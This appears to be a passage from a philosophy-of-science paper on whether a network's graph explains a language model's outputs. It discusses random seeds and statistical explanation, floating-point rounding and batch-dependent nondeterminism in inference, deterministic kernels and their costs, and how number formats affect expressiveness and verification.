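
Rios's proposal stops at the logits, but a user who asks "Why did it say that?" is asking about the text. A separate program, the decoder, picks each token in that text. A decoder that picks at random according to the probabilities is called a sampler.

The gap is wider for AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions, carry them out and respond to the results. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by where they enter the system. Besides the sampler and the server's arithmetic, they list the material the system adds to the prompt, the code that turns the model's text into an action, and the tools and databases the agent consults. In their running example, whether a customer support agent looks up an order or passes a refund dispute to a human depends on a few sampled tokens. Recording the random numbers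 would make those tokens repeatable, but the order database may have changed in the meantime.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. The sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and prints "yes" if u is below 0.6 and "no" otherwise.

The number u usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula that turns a seed into numbers that look random. A toy version with sixteen possible seeds, from 0 to 15, multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3 and takes the remainder after division by 16. Dividing that remainder by 16 gives u:

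| Seed | 5 × seed + 3 | Remainder | u | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 | 6 | 0.375 | "yes" |
| 11 | 58 | 10 | 0.625 | "no" |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 0.8125 | "no" |

Ten of the sixteen seeds give "yes", the closest sixteen seeds can get to 0.6. Anyone who knows the probabilities, the formula and the seed can derive the token. Hydari and Iqbal argue by induction that the same is true of longer texts. If two copies of a model have the same context, compute the same logits and have generators in the same state, they pick the same token. Their contexts and generators then still match at the next step, and so on to the end.

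The output also depends on the sampler's settings, such as the temperature T, the number by which the sampler divides the logits before applying softmax. At T = 1, the probabilities here are 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 0.5, they are about 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 2, about 0.55 and 0.45. Seed 11 therefore gives "no" at T = 1 but "yes" at T = 0.5. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually use greedy decoding instead, which here always gives "yes".

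### Whether the seed explains the answer

Suppose the model outputs "no" with seed 2. The seed seems to count as part of an explanation on the deductive-nomological account, since the formula, the seed and the dividing line at 0.6 together entail "no". It also passes Woodward's test, because changing it to 7 would have changed the output. If the model output "yes" a minute ago and "no" just now, and only the seed was different, then the seed explains the difference.

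The seed is a poor answer to most other questions. Suppose a programmer lists the tokens in the opposite order, so that "no" occupies the interval from 0 to 0.4. The network and its probabilities are unchanged, but seed 2 now gives "yes" and seed 7 gives "no". Which seed gives which answer therefore depends on the conventional order of the tokens. Someone worried that the model might output "no" at all wants to know why "no" has a probability of 0.4, and the seed doesn't affect that probability.

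Hempel's inductive-statistical model is an attempt to explain events with probabilities. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, repeats one of Hempel's examples. John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. The explanation works by showing that his recovery was nearly certain. A probability of 0.6 for "yes" is well short of that, and "no" is less likely than not.

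In *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, Hempel (1968) supposes that people infected with the malaria parasite have a 0.9 probability of developing malaria, but that people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have a 0.95 probability of not developing it. If Jones is infected and has the gene, true premises support opposite conclusions. Hempel's remedy was to use the narrowest relevant class to which we currently know the case belongs. With a sampler, this removes the probability once somebody reads the seed in a log, because the narrowest class is then runs with seed 2, all of which give "no".

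Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, rejects the demand that an explanation show its outcome was highly probable. He imagines a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. It would be strange if we could explain why it stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, since the same process produces both results.

Railton's main example is a uranium-238 nucleus that decays during a very short interval, although such nuclei last for billions of years on average. To explain the decay, he first derives from quantum theory a law that gives every undisturbed nucleus of this kind a definite probability of decaying in that time. He then states that this was such a nucleus, deduces its probability of decaying, and adds in parentheses that it did decay. The rest of the explanation doesn't entail that the nucleus decayed, and Railton thinks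 it shouldn't, because the decay didn't have to happen.

A language model seems to fit this pattern well. The graph and the input yield a probability of 0.4 for "no", and we add that the sampler selected it. If the sampler had selected "yes", only the probability and the remark about the sampler would change. The graph also provides a basis for explanation that a count of past answers lacks. After 1,000 runs, a user could predict from the count that about 40 per cent of the next thousand answers will be "no". But Hempel denied in 1962 that such forecasts, like predicting next month's traffic deaths from past figures, are explanations, because they don't appeal to any law.

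But Railton's model applies only to indeterministic processes: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." If a quantum device supplies the random number u, his explanation of "no" can stop at its probability of 0.4. A pseudorandom generator is deterministic, so if it supplies u, the explanation has to include the seed, even though no user could tell from the text which source was used.

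This is less odd than it looks if we are explaining one particular answer, since the two answers came about in different ways. The seeds hardly matter if we are explaining the pattern over many runs. About 40 per cent of the answers are "no" because the network gives "no" a probability of 0.4 and the draws are spread evenly, whether a formula or a physical process generates them.

### One repeatable run or the whole distribution

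Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model implements a distribution over replies, so one standard reply per prompt hides most of what the model can do. They think researchers should study that distribution and that making outputs identical is the wrong goal. They report that tests with a single greedy run miss rare but dangerous replies and underestimate how often models fail on reworded instructions.

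If a harmful kind of reply appears in one sampled run in 1,000, greedy decoding may never produce it, while 1,000 independent samples have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such reply. Researchers also can't read the distribution over whole replies directly from the network. The logits give the distribution for only the next token, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens.

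However, this is an argument against relying on greedy decoding, and sampled runs can also be reproducible. A researcher who samples 1,000 replies and records the seed for each learns about the distribution and can repeat any run. Joshi and colleagues overlook this option when they define "bitwise determinism", the strictest kind of reproducibility, so that it excludes sampling. They accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits, but they would prioritize keeping outcome frequencies stable and preserving the meaning of replies.

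Repeatable runs are especially useful for interpretability. Suppose that forcing a unit to 0 lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.600 to 0.598. If the probability varies by 0.003 between ordinary runs, the experimenter can't tell whether the unit mattered or the batch changed. If seeds are recorded, a researcher who finds one harmful reply among 1,000 can also run it again and inspect its trace. Joshi and colleagues criticize determinism because an exploit, once found, works every time, but that repeatability helps anyone trying to explain the exploit.

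Determinism can also help in reinforcement learning, where a model generates replies and learns from their scores. If the program that generates the replies rounds differently from the one that trains the model, the model in effect learns from a slightly different model's replies. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that batch-invariant code removed this mismatch and produced bit-for-bit identical outputs over 1,000 runs, but that an early version reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. A newer method, LLM-42, checks outputs, and redoes them if necessary, only for the requests that need determinism. A laboratory may accept slower inference for an experiment, but a company that answers millions of casual questions has little reason to.

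### Determined without being explained, and the reverse

Even if engineers fixed every output, premise 3 would not establish that the graph explains them. Railton gives the example of deducing that the weather will turn bad from the fact that atmospheric pressure is falling and a law that bad weather follows whenever it falls. Falling pressure is a real cause, unlike the shadow of a flagpole, but Railton thinks the deduction explains poorly because it doesn't show how the pressure affects the weather. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly concede that researchers know a network's weights and operations completely and still don't understand it. So even when an outcome is determined and we can derive it from its causes, we may not have much of an explanation.

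An explanation does not always need determinism. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, treats statistical explanations as a distinct kind that can be complete without entailing the outcome. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, thinks that restricting explanation to deductions is untenable when physics suggests that the world is indeterministic. On either view, an explanation could still account for the outputs of a network with a truly random step, though a person would need a record of the run to know which output occurred.

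## Floating-point arithmetic: rounding, order of addition and batches

Even under greedy decoding, a server can return different texts for the same prompt, mainly because of rounding, which Rios sets aside in a footnote. A chip that adds the same two numbers always gets the same rounded sum. But rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and on a shared server that order can change with the number of people using it.

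### How computers store numbers

Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation, where 3,450 in decimal is written as 3.45 × 10³. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, illustrates rounding with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which has five digits, so the format stores 1,250 and loses 3.4.

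Real formats use binary digits (bits) and have three parts. The sign is plus or minus, the exponent gives a power of 2, and the significand (or mantissa) holds the digits. Apart from zero and a few special cases, the value is

(−1)^sign × 1.f × 2^exponent

where f is the string of bits in the significand. The number 260 is 1.015625 × 2⁸, or 1.0000010 × 2⁸ with the significand in binary. The leading 1 is always there, so it takes up no storage.

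Three formats matter most for language models:

| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Gap between neighbours, 1 to 2 | Gap between neighbours, 256 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 |

Including the sign bit, FP32 takes 32 bits, while BF16 and FP16 take 16. BF16 covers the same range as FP32, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while FP16 stops at 65,504. To fit that range into 16 bits, BF16 uses coarser steps than either. Language models commonly run in BF16 anyway, because 16-bit numbers need half the memory of 32-bit ones.

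When an exact result falls between two numbers in the format, the chip normally rounds to the nearer one, or to the one whose last bit is 0 if the result is exactly halfway. Even 0.1 has no exact binary form, and in BF16 it becomes 0.10009765625. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), 1.00012 becomes exactly 1 in both 16-bit formats but is off by only about 0.00000004 in FP32.

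### One sum, three answers

Unlike addition of real numbers, floating-point addition isn't associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). An example is 256 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 in BF16, where the next representable numbers after 256 are 258 and 260. The exact value of 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. Ties round to the number whose significand ends in 0, so the result is 256.

| Order of addition | Steps | Result |
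|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 256 + 1 rounds to 256, four times over | 256 |
| Two groups | 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256, 1 + 1 gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258 | 258 |
| Small terms first | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and 256 + 4 = 260 | 260 |

Suppose this sum is the logit for "yes", and "no" has a logit of 258. Greedy decoding picks "no" if the program adds from left to right, and "yes" if it adds the small terms first. If it adds the terms in two groups, the tokens tie. The serving program SGLang breaks ties by picking the token that comes first in its vocabulary, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

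Less contrived sums behave the same way. In BF16, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 gives about 0.2002, but 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 gives about 0.2012. Thinking Machines added eight numbers that cancel exactly (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders. The exact answer is 0, but the program returned 102 different results, all tiny.

Models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Kernels usually keep the running total in a more precise format such as FP32, even when the inputs and the result are in BF16. In FP32, all three orders in the table give 260, so actual differences are much smaller than in this example.

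These differences don't always stay small, because the kernel rounds the total to BF16 at the end. If the exact total is close to 259, one order might give 258.99997 in FP32 and another 259.00003. These round to 258 and 260, so a difference of 0.00006 becomes a difference of 2. Few sums land so close to a halfway point, but a language model computes an enormous number of sums for each token, and later layers use the results of earlier ones.

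### The usual explanation

The order of addition can change the output only if the order varies. Many people assumed that it varied because of concurrency, with parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable sequence. Willison, who writes about language models, says he had believed this too. Yuan and colleagues write that parallel operations can give different results "based on execution order", and Thinking Machines quotes their passage to dispute it.

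Concurrency can change the order of addition. Suppose 100 cores each have to add one number to the same total. An operation called an atomic add guarantees that every number is included, but it doesn't fix the order. Each core adds its number when it finishes, and the finishing order can vary, so two runs on identical inputs can round differently.

Thinking Machines objects that the kernels in ordinary inference don't work this way. It multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. Kernels can avoid atomic adds because there are usually enough separate sums for each core to do whole sums alone. A kernel that has to split a sum of 100 numbers can compute five sums of 20 and then add those in a fixed order. Some kernels used in training rely on atomic adds, but a typical forward pass (one run of the network from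 input to logits) contains none.

This argument removes one explanation of Yuan and colleagues' results without casting doubt on the results. They compared different batch sizes, GPU counts and GPU types, each of which can change the order of addition even if every kernel is repeatable.

### From a busy server to a different word

A GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once, so servers group them into batches. A prompt may share its batch with thirty others when the server is busy, or run alone when it isn't.

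The batch size affects how a kernel divides its work. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. A large batch has enough of these sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results afterwards. In the earlier example, this would mean adding in two groups instead of left to right.

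Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows have no influence on the first, but the results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums of products as large as a million. Each version gave the same result every time it ran.

Attention sums over the earlier tokens in the text, and how it groups the terms can also depend on whether the server processes those tokens together or in parts. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has processed 80 tokens and now receives 48 more. If the kernel handles the old and new tokens separately, it uses three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48. If all 128 arrive together, it uses four blocks, so it groups the terms differently.

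The logits then differ slightly, which changes the token chosen by greedy decoding only when the top candidates are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so the model output "have" instead.

The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first run, the logit for "know" was therefore ahead of the one for "have" by ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125, and in the second the two were practically level. The gaps between "have" and the next three candidates hardly changed, which suggests that only the logit for "know" moved, by about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in one logit would be enough to explain the change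 of word.

After that, the two runs continue from different texts. Gond and colleagues measured the effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server that batched requests as they arrived, with 512 tokens of output each time. In most of the cases they plot, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched completely. After the first difference, the outputs seldom agreed again for more than a few tokens.

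### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines also tested whole replies. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from Alibaba, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. Most of the variety arose later, among the 992, at points where the top candidates for the next token were nearly tied.

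When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence for its diagnosis, since the switch kept the GPU's concurrency and changed only how the kernels divide their sums.

### Which probabilities move

*Beyond Reproducibility* examined probabilities instead of texts. The team ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on four kinds of chip, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. Each test prompt shared its batch with randomly chosen exam questions. The team repeated every configuration 50 times and compared probabilities only up to the first token on which any of the runs differed.

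Most probabilities hardly moved. Those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 were almost constant. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from softmax. With only two tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and a small change d in the gap between the logits changes p by roughly p(1 − p)·d. If the gap changes by 0.125, a probability of 0.5 rises to about 0.531, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to about 0.991.

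The amount of variation was similar across all four models and all four chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If one model's benchmark scores vary more than another's, it is probably because the model has more close calls or writes longer answers. Under greedy decoding, a close call occurs when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.7, that probability may vary visibly without another token overtaking it.

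A sampler can pick a different token even when no two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.600 in one run and 0.603 in another. If both runs use the same random number, the answer changes only if that number falls between 0.600 and 0.603, which happens about three times in a thousand.

Results on batch size differ. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, variation grew as the batch grew from 2 to 16 requests. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with batches of 8 than with 16 or 32. They also varied the number of GPUs, whereas *Beyond Reproducibility* used a single GPU and varied the other prompts in the batch, so the two results may not concern the same effect. Neither supports a general rule that small or large batches reduce variation.

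### Accuracy and length of answers

Yuan and colleagues tested how much this affects benchmark scores. They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, and two were ordinary models. Each model ran under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of Nvidia GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The benchmarks were two sets of mathematics problems and three of programming problems.

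The effect was largest for the reasoning models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. These are the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, with accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
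| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The study's summary describes these as differences of "up to 9%" and 9,000 tokens, but they are standard deviations, which measure typical distance from the average, so the best and worst set-ups were further apart. Still, each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16.

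Longer answers are more likely to differ because every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048. On the 500 problems, more than 90 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. Most of those differences evidently didn't change whether the final answer was correct.

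Yuan and colleagues also tried random sampling, averaging 16 samples per AIME'24 problem in each of six set-ups. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the six averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 samples per problem, FP32 varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points compared with 0.4 for BF16. They attribute most of the variation to limited precision and the reversal to the small number of problems. But new random samples alone could move a 30-problem average by this much, so the greedy results are better evidence about rounding.

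### Agreement between machines

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, wanted to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises, so they had to know how often honest set-ups disagree. They generated replies to 2,000 prompts with random sampling and a fixed seed, then fed each reply to a reference set-up, which ran the serving program vLLM on one Nvidia H200 GPU. At every position, they checked whether the reference would have picked the same token, given the same preceding text and seed.

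| How the reply was produced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as the reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One A100 GPU | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Four H200 GPUs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Four A100 GPUs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| H200 with Hugging Face's software | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Stored attention values cut to 8 bits | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
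| Different seed | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The two 8-billion-parameter models agreed with the reference only about 99 per cent of the time, even when the reply came from the same set-up. This is probably because the model generated the reply one token at a time, while the check processed the whole reply at once, which changes how the kernels divide their sums. Using a different GPU did not visibly change this figure.

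Qwen3-30B-A3B was less stable, possibly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small numerical change can send a token to a different subnetwork. Karvonen and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. The model's output matched the reference less often when it ran on Hugging Face's software than when they deliberately reduced the precision of its stored attention values. Switching between two legitimate implementations can therefore affect the output as much as a change that a customer might want to know about.

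All these figures are for single tokens with the preceding text held fixed, so agreement on whole replies is much lower. If each token had an independent 99 per cent chance of matching, a reply of 100 tokens would match completely about 37 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real mismatches cluster where the model is uncertain. Much of the 99 per cent agreement would also occur by chance, since the row for a different seed shows that unrelated random draws produce the same token at least three-quarters of the time.

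### Making runs repeat, and what it costs

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition in advance. For attention, Thinking Machines does this by fixing the size of each part of a sum instead of the number of parts. It divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232. An ordinary kernel might divide them into four parts of 250 one time and into a different number of parts the next.

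Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the batch. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 short requests in vLLM's normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The increase from 26 to 42 seconds is 61.5 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports this figure as a loss of throughput, but throughput fell by only about 38 per cent.

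LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on these kernels. In September 2025, it reported that the mode increased running time by 34 per cent on average with its two faster attention kernels. The mode also made random sampling repeatable. The sampler adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. It derives the random numbers from the request's own seed, so other requests in the batch can't affect them. At the time, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models and was deterministic only when a model's calculations were split across at most two GPUs.

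LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Two reinforcement learning runs that used it with Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. In a test by Thinking Machines, the rounding mismatch between generating replies and training on them made a reinforcement learning run collapse. Either removing the mismatch or correcting for it statistically prevented the collapse.

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang with 11 requests, only one of which had to be repeatable. Deterministic mode cut throughput for all of them from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with fast ordinary kernels and checks them afterwards, which works because most tokens come out the same anyway.

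For the check, LLM-42 runs the model again on a fixed number of recent tokens, so the kernels always add in the same order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and regenerates everything after it. It also replaces the stored attention values with those from the check, because small differences in them could affect later tokens. When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, throughput was 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, and at most 11 per cent of tokens needed recomputing. These speeds are for one 8-billion-parameter model, and the prototype pauses all requests during each check.

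Yuan and colleagues reduce the rounding errors instead of fixing the order. Running a model entirely in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers to the 500 mathematics problems differed between set-ups.

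The methods restore different kinds of repeatability:

| Method | Same result whatever else is in the batch | Same result on other hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, including SGLang's deterministic mode | Yes | No |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for requests that ask for it | No |
| FP32 or LayerCast | Nearly always | Nearly always, in the set-ups tested |

With greedy decoding or a recorded seed, the first two methods also fix the text a user sees, as long as the provider keeps the same hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues expect that anyone comparing providers will still have to tolerate some numerical variation. FP32 makes disagreements between machines rare but can't rule them out, because it still rounds.

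None of the methods computes the ideal function. A batch-invariant kernel always returns the same rounded result, but that result needn't be more accurate than the ones it replaces. For example, a BF16 kernel that always adds 256 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 from left to right returns 256 every time, although the exact sum is 260.

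## Number formats and hardware: whether they belong in the explanation

A batch-invariant kernel can return the same result every time and still differ from the ideal function. So even when engineers have made a network repeatable, we have to decide whether an explanation should describe the ideal function or the one the hardware computes. The difference is usually tiny, but in some networks the ideal function doesn't match the behavior we want to explain at all.

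### A linear network that isn't linear

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gives the clearest example. A deep linear network has several layers but no activation function, such as ReLU, between them. Each layer only multiplies by weights and adds biases, so mathematically the whole stack is equivalent to a single layer and shouldn't be able to compute functions such as exclusive-or. On a computer it can, because of how FP32 handles numbers very close to zero.

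The smallest positive number that FP32 stores in its normal form is m = 2^−126, or about 1.2 × 10^−38. A format for "subnormal" numbers covers the range between 0 and m, but some software turns it off, and any result closer to zero than m then becomes 0, which is called underflow. OpenAI gives the example of adding 2.5m, −1.6m and m, whose exact sum is 1.9m. If the program starts with the first two, their sum of 0.9m becomes 0 and the total is m. If it starts with the last two, their sum of −0.6m becomes 0 and the total is 2.5m.

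Underflow leaves large values alone and replaces small ones with 0, so it can do the work of an activation function. We can use it to build exclusive-or from four linear steps:

s = x1 + x2

t = m·s

u = t / 2

y = s − (2/m)·u

In exact arithmetic, (2/m)·u equals s, so y is 0 for every input. With underflow, the result is different:

| Input | s | u, exact | y, exact | u, with underflow | y, with underflow |
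|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | m/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | m/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | m | 0 | m | 0 |

If we turn subnormal numbers back on, the computer stores m/2 exactly and y is 0 in every row. The program therefore computes exclusive-or only when subnormal numbers are turned off, and that software setting appears nowhere in its equations.

OpenAI trained a linear network with three layers of weights on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and scaled the activations down until underflow affected them. Backpropagation, the usual training method, calculates the effect of each weight from the formulas of the ideal function, so it doesn't account for underflow. With backpropagation, the network reached 94 per cent accuracy on the training images and 92 per cent on the test images. Evolution strategies try random changes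 to the weights and move towards those that work better when the program runs, so they do take underflow into account. With this method, the network reached more than 99 per cent in training and 96.7 per cent in testing.

Deriving the second network's outputs from its graph in exact arithmetic gives a linear function, which isn't what the network computes. Rios's argument relied on the prediction and the outcome being identical when a network is used as its own explanation. Here they differ, much as they did for the ball and the drag-free model.

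A defender of the model-plus-domain proposal could add underflow to the graph as an operation after each step. The new graph would be nonlinear and predict the outputs correctly. The same fix works for any fixed number format, since we can add a rounding operation after every sum and product. But the graph must then also specify the order of the additions, so two machines that add in different orders have different graphs. The proposal still works, but its graph is no longer the short list of equations that researchers usually analyse.

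Language models don't normally work with numbers near 10^−38, so the study shows what is possible and not what is common.

### Rotary embeddings in BF16

Rounding has a milder effect on ordinary language models. Most of them encode token order with rotary embeddings. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query at position i and a key at position j then depends on their positions only through the distance j − i, because rotating both arrows by the same extra angle leaves the angle between them unchanged. Shifting a whole text by 16 positions should therefore not change attention.

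Suppose both vectors start as (1, 0) and turn by one radian per position. The dot product between neighbouring tokens is then cos 1, or about 0.5403, wherever they are in the text. But if we round the rotated vectors to BF16 before comparing them, positions 0 and 1 give 0.5391, while positions 1 and 2 give 0.5401.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, looked for this effect in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They took 50 texts of 4,096 tokens, shifted all the positions by a constant, and compared the attention before and after. The shift changed the attention in BF16, but the effect disappeared in FP32 with the same weights. Most of the change came from the first token, where the discrepancy grew with text length. The effect was smaller in a model with random weights, so training had amplified it.

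The discrepancy may also affect how well models learn. When engineers pack several documents into one training sequence and confine attention to each document, they can number the positions straight through or restart the numbering at each document. The two schemes are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but Wang and colleagues found that restarting consistently gave better scores on a test of long texts. They suspect BF16 is the cause but say the link needs more research. Training the same pair of models in FP32 would test this more directly.

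### What rounding adds to transformers and takes away

In exact arithmetic, a transformer without position information is permutation equivariant, meaning that shuffling its input tokens shuffles its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that transformers using floating-point arithmetic can lack this property. With rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions, so an attention layer can use the sum to detect the order of its tokens, provided they are all different. It cannot detect the order of the first two tokens, because a + b equals b + a even after rounding.

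Rounding also limits what a network can compute. A long sum of equal terms can stop growing, as the earlier BF16 sum did at 256. Park and colleagues use this kind of effect to show that floating-point transformers can't represent some permutation-equivariant functions on long sequences, although they can represent all such functions on short ones.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a general counterpart to OpenAI's result in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. They show that floating-point networks without a nonlinear activation function can exactly match any target function once its values are rounded to the network's number format. With exact arithmetic, such networks can compute only linear functions plus a constant.

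Other results concern inputs of any length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that with a fixed number of bits per value, transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that logic circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Such circuits provably can't compute parity, which is exclusive-or extended to arbitrarily many inputs. Theorists therefore often assume that the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves an incompleteness theorem for transformers that keep only q decimal places of each value and treat anything above 10^q as infinite.

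Theorems about inputs of unlimited length have little bearing on a model that accepts at most 1,024 tokens, but they matter when the thing to be explained is a whole class of networks. If someone asks why no transformer of a certain kind can compute parity on inputs of every length, the answer may have to cite the number format, even though explaining a single output of one model would not require it.

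### Proofs about a function nobody runs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network's outputs over a whole input domain, typically that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a given one. It derives the proof from the graph and the domain, so verification is perhaps the closest thing in engineering to Rios's proposal. Most verifiers analyze the ideal function, or try to.

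Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a verifier on networks for two image datasets, using 32 images from each. They ran the networks in five standard ways on CPUs and GPUs, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found an image that the running network classified differently from the original, although the verifier had ruled out any such image. The weights stayed the same, but failures ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64 depending on how the networks were run. Jia and Rinard searched for borderline cases, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images. The verifier's own rounding may also have caused some of the failures.

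Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the ideal function as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ the weights. They write the network in use as r(x; θ, E), where E stands for everything relevant about the environment, including the number format, the hardware and the order of operations. If the order can vary, r returns the set of all possible outputs. A verifier is theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for f, and practically sound if they hold for r. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. The model-plus-domain proposal supplies x and θ but leaves out E.

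How much rounding matters depends on the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a verifier that does its own calculations exactly, so the only source of error is the network's rounding. The verifier approves an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than L·ε, where ε is the permitted distance and L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. On three normally trained image classifiers running in FP32, Murray searched for counterexamples to the approved test images at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3 and found none. Counterexamples existed at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are of no practical interest.

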